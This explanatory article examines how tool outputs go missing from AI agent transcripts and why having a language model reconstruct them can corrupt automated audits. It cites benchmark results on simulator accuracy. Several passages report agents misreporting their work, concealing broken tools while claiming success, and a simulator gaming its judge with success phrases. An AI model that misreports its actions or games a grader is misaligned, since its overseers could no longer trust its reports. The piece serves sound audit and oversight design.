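# Risks of Letting a Language Model Fill In Missing Evidence in an Automated Audit

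## How evidence goes missing from an audit and what a model is asked to supply

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools such as databases, command shells or web services. Businesses use agents to answer customers, edit software and issue payments, and afterwards need to check whether the agents followed the rules. A single run can take thousands of steps, so businesses often use an automated audit, in which another program reads the record of the run and decides whether the agent broke a rule. In many cases that program is a second language model.

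When the record of an agent's run lacks what a tool returned, some audit pipelines have a language model infer the missing text and then judge the run using it. A wrong inference can lead the audit to clear an agent that broke a rule, or to produce a finding against one that did not. No known study measures both how often the inferred text is wrong and how many findings change because of it in the same audit, so some of the evidence on these risks comes from related settings.

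### Agents, transcripts and judges

An agent works in a loop. It sends a tool call, which names a tool and supplies arguments, such as an order number. The tool returns a tool output, such as the order's record, which the agent reads before choosing its next step. The output lets the agent see the state, meaning the contents of the database, files or service that the tool reads and changes. An auditor without access to the database relies on the same output to see the state. A transcript, which engineers also call a log or trace, is the stored record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

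The judge is the model or program that reads the transcript and returns one of three verdicts: violation, no violation or undetermined. A false violation is a verdict of violation on a run that followed the rule, and a missed violation is a verdict of no violation on a run that broke it.

Results alone would be a poor substitute for transcripts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make this case for benchmark tests, which typically report only pass or fail. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project. They list failures that researchers found only by reading logs, including agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. They also caution that it can be hard to establish exactly what an agent saw,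 because the benchmark, the model's provider and the software wrapped around the model each supply part of its input.

### A refund with an empty lookup

Suppose a shop allows its agent to give refunds only within 30 days of delivery. The transcript of one run contains an order lookup with its output missing, then a refund of $180, then a message from the agent telling the customer that the order arrived 12 days ago. The lookup actually returned a delivery date 47 days in the past, so the refund came 17 days too late.

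The transcript is authentic, and the agent did look up the order, pay the refund and write that message. It may have misread the date, mixed up two orders or made the figure up, but the surviving record doesn't show which. It would also fit a compliant run in which the order really had arrived 12 days before.

A careful judge could return "undetermined", or the auditor could ask the shop for the order record. The pipeline could instead have a model write the missing output. That model has the order number, the refund and the agent's message, which all suggest a recent delivery, because an agent that had read "47 days" would presumably have refused the refund. So the model may well write an order record with a delivery date 12 days back. The judge then compares 12 days with the 30-day limit and clears the run, missing the violation. The invented record might be plausible, with the right field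 names and a sensible date, but it is inaccurate because it doesn't match the ground truth, which is the output that the real tool produced. Its date also comes from the agent being audited, so the judge has in effect accepted the agent's own account as proof.

### Why outputs go missing

Some outputs are too long to keep because a language model can take in only so much text at once. The software around an agent therefore limits how much each tool may return. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, displays a warning when a tool connected through MCP, a standard for attaching outside services to a model, returns more than 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The default maximum is 25,000 tokens. Results over the threshold are saved to a file on disk, and the conversation keeps only a reference to the file. A tool's developer can raise the threshold up to 500,000 characters.

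OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex, its coding agent, limits storage to 12,000 tokens per tool output. Pydantic, which publishes a library for building agents, offers a limiter that by default moves outputs of 10,000 characters or more into separate storage. The limiter's options for truncating or summarizing an output keep no copy and leave a note for the model to run the tool again. An auditor who finds a file reference can recover the output by obtaining the file, but has no file to obtain if the output was truncated without a copy.

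It also matters which copy of the output was shortened. If the software shortened the output before the agent read it, the transcript shows the auditor what the agent saw. If the software shortened only the stored or displayed copy, the agent saw more than the auditor does. The tianpan.co blog post *Silent Tool Truncation* describes both cases, including a viewer that shows developers a snippet while the model receives the whole response. LangChain, another maker of agent software, documents a limit on what the auditor receives. Its audit hooks, small programs that run when an agent uses a tool, receive the call's arguments in full but only a capped portion of the output. An order record with the delivery date near the end could lose the date this way.

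Some evidence is missing for privacy reasons. An order record contains a name and an address, so there is good reason to keep it out of a log that many employees can open. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for collecting data about running software, lists a tool's name as "Recommended" and its arguments and result as "Opt-In", with a warning that both may contain sensitive information. The standard also advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, citing storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and logging a reference to it.

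According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code's exported traces similarly redact tool inputs and outputs unless the operator switches them on, and even then the software cuts the content at 60 KB by default. Spencer Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, says the tool-result event contains the names of the tool and its server, whether the call succeeded, and its duration. For the refund, such a log would show that the order lookup succeeded and how long it took. Another of Anthropic's log formats truncates any argument string over 512 characters and limits the whole set of arguments to about 4,000 characters.

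Some events never reach the recorder. Claude Code does not pass its export settings to the programs it starts, so a program the agent runs from the shell does not report to the operator's log collector unless somebody configures it separately. If the collector is unreachable, Anthropic explains, the agent keeps running normally and the software by default drops the data without raising an error. *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, an essay by the developer of the open-source recorder AgentTrace, also describes events missed because hooks start after the session has begun or because network requests bypass the monitored route. AgentTrace can link its entries with cryptographic hashes so that any later edit is detectable, but according to the essay, an unbroken chain proves only that nobody altered the stored entries, not that the recorder received every event.

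Finally, companies delete records on a schedule. Claude Code saves everything that passes through its tools to a transcript on the user's disk and deletes that file after 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Data usage* also gives 30 days as the standard retention period on the company's side for commercial customers, with an option to retain nothing. For direct users of its models, Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for other agreements, policy enforcement and legal duties. An auditor who takes up a complaint six weeks after a refund may therefore find that the full transcript has been deleted, while a shorter operational log still lists the calls without their outputs.

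These documents are direct evidence of how current products behave at their default settings, but not of how many real audits have such gaps. An operator can avoid most of these gaps by changing the settings in time.

### The case for preserved evidence

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that an agent system cannot be accountable unless it is auditable. They call a system accountable if an auditor can determine whether it complied with its rules and assign responsibility when it did not, and auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do so. In their main example, an office agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email, and the next day someone discovers that the email disclosed information it should not have. Someone must then establish what happened, whether it broke a policy and who or what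 was responsible. They write that in most deployed systems nobody can do this with confidence.

Their framework separates coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, from fidelity, the average share of needed details that survive for each recorded action. If a log notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data, it covers the action, but an auditor can't recover what happened. Suppose the auditor of the refund run needs the tool, the arguments and the output for each action. The lookup and the refund both appear, so coverage is 2/2. If the refund's entry is complete and the lookup lacks only its output, fidelity is (2/3 + 1)/2, or about 0.83, so both scores are fairly high even though the delivery date is missing.

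For this reason Nian and colleagues give a rule three possible results when an auditor checks it against a record: comply, violate and undecidable. They prove a short proposition. Let a rule require a set of fields. If even one of those fields is absent from every step that could have supplied it, the rule is undecidable from that record. The refund rule requires two dates and the test

refund date − delivery date ≤ 30 days.

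Without the delivery date, the subtraction cannot be done, however many other events the log contains. The authors say this is not a deep result. In practice, though, leaving one field out of a log's design makes a whole class of rules uncheckable in every run, and no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace in the surviving material.

The qualification about traces matters because a missing field's value may still appear elsewhere in the transcript. A shipping notice, for example, might give the delivery date. The agent's message also gives one, but the framework can't establish whether that statement is adequate evidence. Its scale for the integrity of evidence measures resistance to tampering, from no protection to digital signatures, so a signed transcript containing the agent's false "12 days ago" would earn the highest grade. An auditor has to decide separately whether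 to accept an agent's statement in place of the database's answer.

The authors tested a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs and records the arguments, the output and the policy decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, so it is hard to object that keeping good records slows an agent down. The privacy objection is harder to answer, and the authors concede that they have not established which privacy protections would leave a record good enough for an audit.

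They also ran recovery experiments with groups of four to six agents. Their method plants statistical signals in the text as the agents write it, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. It credited 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent across the tested settings. This evidence comes from a related problem, since identifying who wrote a passage is different from establishing what a database returned. The method also works only if someone installs it beforehand, and they state that this kind of recovery cannot check policies. All the tools were their own, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of one deployed system from record to verdict. The proposition about missing fields follows from the definitions and does not depend on these experiments.

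### Three practices that are easy to confuse

A company that wants a decision on every run won't welcome "undecidable" as an answer, and a language model can nearly always produce text to fill in for the missing evidence. The value of that text depends on what evidence it replaces.

In reconstruction, a model infers a real output that is missing from the transcript. The lookup in the refund audit returned a particular date, which the agent read, so the model's version either matches that date or does not. The AgentTrace essay proposes labeling every important fact in a record, for example as observed, inferred, missing, truncated, redacted or reconstructed. With such labels, a reader of the refund audit would at least see that the 12-day delivery date came from a model and not from the shop's database.

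In live simulation, a model invents the tool outputs during a test, and the agent under test acts on them. Nian and colleagues cite ToolEmu, which uses a language model to emulate tools, as a way of looking for risks across 36 high-stakes toolkits. Suppose a simulator returns a delivery date 47 days in the past and the agent pays the refund anyway. The judge then has sound evidence that the agent broke the rule in the test, because the agent really saw the invented date and there is no actual parcel for it to misdescribe. A simulator can still behave unlike the real tool, which weakens any prediction about how the agent will act in service but leaves the record of the test intact. Success in live simulation therefore does little to vindicate reconstruction, because a model can write order records convincing enough for a useful test without knowing when a particular customer's parcel arrived.

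A judge may also infer hidden state from outputs that are present. Suppose the transcript includes the refund tool's reply, "accepted", and the judge concludes that $180 left the shop's account. The reply is genuine, but the conclusion is uncertain because "accepted" might mean only that the request had joined a queue. In the running example, the judge has no such reply to work from, because the lookup's reply is the missing item. Inferring hidden state overlaps somewhat with reconstruction, since a model reconstructing a lookup has to guess what the database held at the time. But an auditor can show readers the genuine reply so that they can test the inference, and has no original to show them for a reconstructed lookup.

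## Deciding whether a missing output can be recovered or only guessed

When a transcript lacks a tool output, the auditor should start with the sources closest to the original event. The tool provider's log may contain the output. If it doesn't, the auditor can run the call again against a saved copy of the state, look for the stored result of an identical call, or run a coded replica of the tool. A language model's guess comes last because, unlike the other four, it can't add evidence about this run from outside the transcript.

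### Getting the output from the tool's side

In the refund case, the shop's order system may have logged its reply to the lookup, including the delivery date. The auditor could then recover the reply, provided the shop kept the log and the auditor can match the entry to the call, for instance by a request number. But provider logs have gaps too. CloudTrail, the logging service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, records who called a service, when, and with what parameters. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, the field for the service's response is null for read-only calls, and CloudTrail omits the field's content if it exceeds 100 KB. By default, CloudTrail also leaves out data events, such as reads of individual stored items, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. An auditor could therefore have proof that the agent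 looked up the order without knowing what the system returned.

Even a complete provider log may differ from what the agent read. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines formatters, code that turns a tool's internal result into text for a model. That text can omit or misstate information the code has, such as whether a list of results was cut short. In the refund case, whether the agent broke the 30-day rule depends on the true delivery date, so the shop's database is enough. But to tell whether the agent misreported the lookup, the auditor needs the formatted text the agent received.

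If no log holds the output, the auditor can run the lookup again. The current database is enough if the value hasn't changed since the original call. A delivery date usually stays the same unless someone corrects or deletes the record, but a stock count may change within minutes. For values that may have changed, the auditor needs a copy of the state from the time of the call, such as a database backup, plus the same version of the tool and the same arguments. Re-running the whole agent is a poor substitute because it rarely reproduces a failed run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives three reasons: the model's responses vary even at its least random setting, tools read state that has since changed, and retries alter how many times a step runs.

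Even with a saved database, a lookup that computes "days since delivery" from the current date would return 89 six weeks after the refund where the agent saw 47, unless the auditor also set the clock back. Random results, such as a sampled list, won't repeat unless somebody recorded the random seed. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an agent runtime whose rules forbid code to read the clock or random values directly. The runtime supplies recorded or reproducible values instead. Its strict replay runs the code again, compares each event with the stored log and raises an error at the first one that differs. An auditor can similarly re-run calls whose outputs survive. If the new outputs don't match the surviving ones, the saved state is probably wrong for the missing call as well.

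Repeating a call can do harm if the call changes something. Repeating a refund, unlike repeating a lookup, could pay the customer twice. Chawla and Koul advise re-running destructive tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. An error message in the transcript doesn't prove that the first attempt had no effect. The payments company Stripe tells developers in *Advanced error handling* to treat the result of a request that returned a "500" server error as indeterminate, because the request might have had side effects.

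How much an auditor can replay also depends on how well the files were kept. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 run records from a system in which agents develop trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor had to find specified pieces of evidence. When the files were sorted by stage of work and linked to each other, the model found all the evidence, and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. The model found 43.2 percent of the evidence when the same files were unsorted and 27.6 percent when it had only the final files. The researchers could not replay any of the decisions in either case.

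### Reusing the result of an identical call

The stored result may be in a cache, in another run's transcript or earlier in the same one. The call that produced it must match the call with the missing output in more than tool name and arguments. In *TVCACHE*, Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that prints the file foo.py, patches it and prints it again with the same command. The patch makes the first result wrong for the second call. Nakajima's runtime finds stored tool responses by tool name and arguments, which alone can't distinguish the two prints. Chawla and Koul's recorder numbers the calls, so the second print gets the second stored result.

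TVCACHE speeds up agent training by reusing tool results, but only when the whole sequence of earlier tool calls matches. In a sandbox that only the agent can change, the same sequence should produce the same state. But customers, couriers and staff all change a shop's database, so two runs with matching histories may read different records. The auditor therefore has to consider how long such a value stays valid. *ToolCaching* (2026) gives a range from weeks for encyclopedia queries to seconds for financial data or sensor readings. A lookup of the same order an hour after the refund would be strong evidence of the delivery date, but one made before the parcel arrived would be useless.

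When a call creates or changes something, the provider may keep the result so that a repeated call can return it. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that a client can attach a unique key to a request, and that Stripe saves the first response and returns it for any repeat with the same key. An auditor who had the refund's key could therefore recover the payment system's reply without sending the refund twice. However, Stripe may remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old and then treats a repeat as a new request, so a late attempt could issue a second refund. The keys have no effect on reads, so the auditor could not use them to recover the order lookup.

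### Coded replicas and the MCP-Persona test

If the real tool is unavailable, someone may be able to write a program that imitates it. The program still needs the state, because even code that formats order records perfectly cannot return this customer's delivery date unless someone loads it. Its logic may also differ from the original. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to convert the source code of real MCP servers into Python programs. The model first tries to reproduce the full behavior, but if tests fail, it may simplify the internal logic as long as the inputs and outputs keep their original format. That is sensible for producing training data, but an auditor would need to know which tools were simplified.

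Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, measured how closely such replicas match real servers. They imitated tools from personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and the workplace app Lark. To learn how the real tools behave, they set up test accounts, wrote valid calls by hand and expanded that set automatically. They also had a language model corrupt valid calls, for example by omitting a required field or exceeding a numerical limit, to record how each server refuses a bad request. A language model then used the recorded calls and responses to write a Python program for each tool. The program takes the stored context and a call, and returns an updated context and a response.

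The researchers tested fidelity with all 14 Lark tools and 50 real interaction traces, half successful and half failed. A replica could fail just because its data lacked, say, a particular user, so they inferred from each trace the state that must have existed before the real call and loaded it into the simulator. They then replayed the recorded inputs and compared the simulated responses with the real ones. Their baseline simulated the same tools from documentation alone.

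| Measure | Documentation only | Coded replica |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on success or failure | 58.0% | 94.0% |
| F1 score for successful calls | 53.3% | 93.8% |
| Real failures simulated as successes | 8 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Real successes simulated as failures | 13 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Similarity of wording, four measures (0 to 1) | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

The F1 score combines the share of simulated successes that were real with the share of real successes that the simulator reproduced. A language model decided whether each response counted as a success, because a server's status flag can indicate success even when the message contains an error code.

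The replicas did far better than the baseline, and they clearly learned things from recorded behavior that the documentation left out. But the 94 percent is a rough figure, because the test used only 50 traces from one application. The test also doesn't check the delivery date, which the refund audit needs most. Two responses can agree on "success" and still give different dates. Changing 47 to 12 in a long order record would hardly affect the wording scores. The researchers also rebuilt the state from traces that contained the real responses. An auditor who lacks the response has to get the state from somewhere else, so the result shows how well a replica can do once the state has been recovered.

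### What a model's guess can add

Suppose every other source has failed and the pipeline asks a language model for the missing output. Let X be the real output, T the surviving transcript, K the general knowledge the model brings, including any documentation in its prompt, and G its guess. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents models trained to predict tool outputs, writes a prediction as a function of the prompt, the earlier interaction and the current action. A model filling a gap in an audit may also see what came after the call, but the form is the same:

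G = f(T, K, r)

Here r is the randomness in the model's choice of words. X doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the real output can affect the guess only through whatever T and K already contain about it. The randomness has no connection with the shop's database. Given T and K, the guess and the real output are therefore independent:

P(X | T, K, G) = P(X | T, K)

If someone already has the transcript and the model's general knowledge, reading the guess should not change how sure they are of the delivery date.

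Suppose 100 runs leave transcripts like the one in the refund case, and the order really was recent in 90 of them. The model fills the gap with "12 days" every time. Each refund still has a 10 percent chance of having broken the rule, but the judge now sees a value in a tool-output field that used to be empty, and may clear all 100. Asking the model ten times doesn't help, because ten guesses from the same transcript add no new evidence about the order. Their agreement shows only how likely the model is to give that answer.

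A guess can still be useful to a reader who has not worked out everything that T and K imply. For example, if a shipping notice deep in the transcript gives the delivery date, a model that finds it saves the auditor some work. The auditor can then check the notice and cite it as evidence instead of the reconstructed record.

Sometimes the transcript fully determines the missing output. If an agent writes a short file and immediately prints it, and nothing else touches the file, the printed text must be what the agent wrote. *Qwen-AgentWorld* separates such cases from others when it scores a simulator's predictions. Deterministic content, such as the result of a calculation, must match the real output exactly. Content that existed before the run, such as the version of an installed program, only has to have the right format and look plausible, as does runtime metadata, such as timestamps and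 process numbers, because these details can't be derived from what the simulator is given. These rules are fair for grading a simulator but risky in an audit. The delivery date was in the database before the agent asked for it, so a plausible wrong date could pass.

K is in the equation because a capable model often knows how an API, the interface through which programs call a tool, behaves. If the order system, according to its documentation, rejects numbers shorter than eight digits, and the agent sent six, the model can infer that the lookup returned an error. A model may also have memorized the contents of a public web page that an agent fetched. But it can't infer the date one customer's parcel arrived from general knowledge of order systems.

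*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen et al., 2026) builds this distinction into a simulator that draws on recordings of earlier runs. A recording may show how a terminal displays a file, but it doesn't establish that the file exists in a new run. The simulator labels each retrieved piece of evidence as supporting, uncertain or "format-only", and treats any fact missing from its representation of the current run as unknown. Other customers' order records would be format-only evidence for the missing lookup, because they show which fields to expect but not the missing date.

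The experiments suggest that models' knowledge of tools is also less complete than the objection assumes. In Wang and colleagues' test, the documentation-only baseline agreed with the real server on success or failure 58 percent of the time, when chance would give about 50 percent. Long and colleagues had an agent play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, inside a simulation run by a plainly prompted model. The agent completed 97 percent of the tasks there, but when the researchers replayed its actions in the real game, only 3 percent succeeded. This figure doesn't estimate the error in a single reconstructed lookup, because one mistake in a live simulation can spoil many later turns. Still, the simulator stayed consistent with its own earlier answers, and that consistency was not evidence that the answers were true.

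### When the guess confirms the agent's own statement

Suppose the shop also requires its agent to report tool outputs correctly to customers. If the judge has the real order record, it compares the agent's "12 days" with the database's 47 and finds the statement false. If the record is missing, the model that fills the gap again takes its date from the agent's message, so the judge compares 12 with 12 and reports that the message matches the order record.

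The judge would reach the same result if the parcel really had arrived 12 days earlier, so the comparison cannot detect a false statement. A reader of the audit sees that the agent and the database agree, but both figures come from the agent. This apparent agreement occurs more reliably as the model gets better at fitting its guess to the transcript.

Hiding the agent's message would stop the model from copying it, but the model would still have to guess the missing date, because the transcript doesn't supply it however it is arranged. From the refund alone, the model might write 9 days, or 20, and the judge could then accuse an agent that had truthfully reported 12.

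Agents misreport their work often enough for this to matter. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 sampled reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 percent of them. It separately classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected, and 45 of these misdescribed what the agent had measured, done or found in a check. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number pending had risen from 6 to 14, although the directory listing showed 10. If that listing had been missing, a model filling it in could have copied the 14. It could also have worked out the right number if the transcript still showed the six original files and the four new ones, but the refund transcript doesn't allow a similar calculation.

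Yang and colleagues left another 56 claims unresolved because the records did not show what state the work was in at the relevant time. They also built a detector that compares an agent's claims with the records made before the report, and it caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims in their evaluation. The detector relies on those records being independent of the report, and a reconstruction copied from the report would not be independent.

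The risk may be greatest when a tool has failed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Guo and colleagues in which agents faced broken tools or missing files, concealed the problem and reported success. If the missing output was an error message, a model that reads that false report will probably fill in a successful result. Training can add to this tendency. During training on scores from a language-model judge, the *Qwen-AgentWorld* simulator began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predicted outputs. The phrases raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate, and the researchers had to add checks to counter them.

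An audit can also leave the gap unfilled. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports that its test software rewrote some logs and left their lists of tool outputs empty. The researchers decided that they could not use those logs to evaluate whether evidence supported the agents' decisions. When the same software could not extract a decision from an agent's text, it filled the gap with a default, such as "investigate" for compliance cases. The condensed records don't mark which decisions are defaults, so the researchers could report only how often the recorded labels agreed and could not treat every repeated label as the agent's own choice.

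## How often inferred tool outputs differ from the real ones

The closest evidence on how often inferred tool outputs are wrong comes from research on simulators, in which a model predicts what a tool will return and researchers check the prediction against the real tool or a written specification. Error rates vary from about 1 percent to 90 percent, mainly because the studies define errors differently and give the model different amounts of information.

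### Four measures of a correct output

Suppose the shop's real reply to the missing order lookup had six fields: order number, item, price, carrier, status and delivery date. A model reconstructs the reply and gets the first five right, but it puts the delivery 12 days before the refund when it was really 47 days before.

| Measure | What it compares | Result for this record |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The whole text, character by character | Fails |
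| Field-level match | The value in each field | Five of six right, delivery date wrong |
| Resulting-state match | What the database contains after the call | Fails, because the record implies a different delivery date from the one stored |
| Plausibility rating | A judge's opinion of whether the output looks real | Passes |

Exact match is easy to automate but strict, since it counts a reordered field as a failure. An auditor mostly needs a field-level match on the fields the rule uses. An average over all fields can mislead, as it does for this record, which scores 83 percent even though its one error is in the field that decides the case. Resulting-state match matters most for calls that change something. A model may correctly infer that a refund tool replied "accepted" and still be wrong about how the refund changed the customer's balance.

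*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, names exact match on each attribute of the state as the main measure for a single step. Plausibility needs a separate score. *WebWorld* (2026), which presents a web page simulator, uses one score for whether a predicted page correctly shows the effect of a click and another for whether a judge finds it more realistic than the real page. A simulated page can score higher than the real one for realism, so that score does not measure accuracy. The same limit applies to the discriminator test in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where a model mistook simulated coding runs for real ones up to 49.5 percent of the time.

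### Predictions with the state and the code supplied

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested how well language models can predict what a tool does when they have almost all the information they need. They started with 191 small software systems from EnvScaler, a project that generates working business applications and their databases as code. An agent used each system for up to 30 steps while a program recorded every call, its output, and the state before and after. From these records they selected 400 calls in 167 systems. Of these, 20 failed, 80 succeeded without changing the state, and 300 made one to 12 changes to it.

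Each of seven models received the full state before the call, the call and the tool's source code. In the refund case, the equivalent would be the shop's order database and the program that reads it. The model had to write the tool's output and list every change to the state. A program then applied those changes to the starting state and compared the result with the true final state. The output score and the state score each required an exact match, and no language model took part in the grading.

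| Model | Output match, no change | State match, no change | Output match, state changed | State match, state changed | State match, state changed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 100% | 68.7% | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83% | 100% | 64.3% | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 100% | 75.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 100% | 72.7% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
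| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 99% | 12.0% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68% | 99% | 21.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 77% | 100% | 81.7% | 21.3% | 22.0% |

When the call changed nothing, the models got the state right 99 to 100 percent of the time, but these cases were easier because the correct answer was an empty list. When the call did change something, they got the whole state right only 10 to 23 percent of the time. They were right in 36 to 72 percent of cases with one change, but in at most 4 percent with five changes.

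Comparing the predicted output with the real one would often have missed an error in the predicted state. Liu and colleagues report that, when DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the wrong state for updates with three or more changes, the predicted output still matched the real one in 50 to 64 percent of cases. That range may be too low, because their more detailed figures for updates with three to six changes give about 60 to 80 percent, depending on the model. In a later and larger set of samples, DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the output of all 100 calls that made three changes but got the resulting state right for none of them.

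A reconstructed output can match the real one and still mislead an auditor who uses it to follow what happened next. Suppose an agent cancels an order and the tool outputs "Order cancelled". A model could reconstruct that message perfectly but miss that the cancellation also returned a gift card to the customer's account. If the next output is missing too, the model will reconstruct it from the wrong balance.

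Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, the other two models for which the researchers give this breakdown, made fewer silent errors because they often got the output's format wrong as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models might be safer in a simulator that watches for mismatched outputs. This advantage disappears in an audit, where nobody has the real output to compare against.

### How much of the failure comes from strict scoring

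Some of the outputs that failed to match were wrong only in format. When a tool returned a structured record containing "success: False" and "error: Security not found", Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote only "Security not found", which would tell an auditor the same thing. This explains why the model matched just 15 percent of the outputs from failed calls while getting the state right every time. When the model reasoned before answering, its output match on state-changing calls rose from 12 to 61 percent, but its state match rose only from 17.3 to 19.7 percent, so most of the gain in output match was probably in formatting.

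Some mismatches were more serious. In one case, the real tool call failed, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted "Workout scheduled successfully". An audit that relied on this prediction would treat the workout as scheduled when it wasn't.

Timestamps also caused failures, because some tools write the current time into the database and no model can work out the exact time from the code. In one example, a tool that checks one-time login codes had to make five changes. Qwen3.5-397B found all five but put the timestamp about 34 seconds late, and the scoring program marked the whole state wrong. Few audit rules would depend on a 34-second difference, although a rule about when a login code expires might.

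Timestamps and other values generated during the run can't explain most of the errors. They appeared in 23 to 28 percent of the failed updates with three or more changes. For GPT-5.4, the share was 28 percent of 202 failures. Even if these values were the only errors in those predictions and were not counted, the model's success rate on updates of this size would have risen only from 19 to about 42 percent.

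Many of the remaining errors would matter to an auditor. Among failed predictions for updates that should have added a new item to the database, 68 to 79 percent left the item out. In one example, a tool for returning borrowed equipment changed four existing fields and created a log entry. Four models predicted the same wrong status for the equipment, a plausible value that appeared nowhere in the tool's code, so an auditor could not have caught that error by comparing their answers.

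Models also invented reasons for a tool to refuse a valid request. In one test, a call submitted three wildlife observations, and the real tool accepted all three. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the tool would reject them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 predicted that it would reject ordinary latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 correctly predicted success but filled in wrong details.

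In another case, the prompt gave a task's status as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error message saying the task was already complete. Liu and colleagues think the model relied on how task software usually behaves instead of the record in the prompt. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The example shows that a model may not use the right evidence even when an audit supplies it.

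The small samples call for some caution. The benchmark had only 20 failed calls, and some of the groups with many changes contained four to six samples, so one answer could move a score by 17 to 25 percentage points. Scores also didn't fall steadily as the number of changes in an update grew. Several models did better with seven changes than with five or six, because some large updates repeated one simple change, such as blocking out each day of a holiday booking.

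The researchers therefore ran a second test with 1,300 samples, 100 for each number of changes from zero to 12. State match was 53 to 81 percent with one change, 22 to 39 percent with two and 1 to 6 percent with five. It rose to between 6 and 24 percent with seven. The larger test confirms that models perform poorly when several things change together, but it doesn't support a precise error rate for every kind of tool.

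Turning on reasoning made only a modest difference. Among the original 400 calls, the models got the state right on 19 to 25 percent of state-changing calls with reasoning and 10 to 23 percent without it. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved the most, from 10 to 19 percent, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7 percent. Training helped somewhat more. A small model trained for this task got the state right in 45.3 percent of all 400 cases, ahead of every larger model tested without reasoning, but it also did badly on most updates with five or more changes.

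### What an auditor has to work with

An auditor with both the state and the tool's code can usually run the code instead of using a language model. Auditors who use reconstruction normally lack at least one of these, so the model has to infer what the database contained as well as what the tool did with it. Liu and colleagues deliberately tested only how well models infer what the tool did, and they caution that their results need separate checking where a tool's rules are hidden.

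Even a complete copy of the state may not solve the problem if it is too large to fit in a prompt. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a fixed selection of documents or records can include a lot of irrelevant material and still leave out the facts needed to predict the next output. In the refund case, a prompt might contain the shop's returns policy and hundreds of orders but not the order in question.

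The low state scores can't be used directly as an error rate for the missing order lookup, because a lookup reads the database without changing it. On the 80 successful calls that changed nothing, the models matched the real output 65 to 84 percent of the time, and some misses differed only in format. But their prompts contained the equivalent of the delivery date, which a model filling the gap in the refund audit wouldn't have.

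An audit transcript may also show what the agent did after the missing output, which these models did not see. If the agent next opens a file called "invoice_0423.pdf", the missing directory listing probably included that file. Later steps can improve a reconstruction, but they can also introduce errors, as the agent's false "12 days ago" does in the refund case. None of these tests measures which effect is larger in real audits.

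*Qwen-AgentWorld* tested models in a position closer to an auditor's. They had to predict outputs from the earlier interaction, usually without a full copy of the state. The test used 2,170 real outputs from agents working with databases, search engines, terminals, code and graphical interfaces. A judge compared each prediction with the real output and scored its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The best model averaged 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. Three judges each ranked factual accuracy lowest of the five qualities.

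A score of 58 combines five ratings, and a prediction can earn points for good formatting even when its facts are wrong, so the score is not the percentage of outputs that were right. The result still suggests that getting the facts right is harder for these models than producing something in the right form.

Stronger models released since these tests may make fewer mistakes when tracing a tool's code, so they could do much better on *EnvSimBench*, where most of the answer is already in the prompt. But better tracing wouldn't help them infer a missing delivery date.

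### Invented facts in PayPal's simulated tools

*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), from PayPal, reports a much lower error rate for Proxy State-Based Evaluation, a method for testing shopping and payment agents without building a working copy of the company's systems. Language models simulate the customer and the tools, while another tracks what the database should contain. A judge then decides whether the agent achieved the customer's goal.

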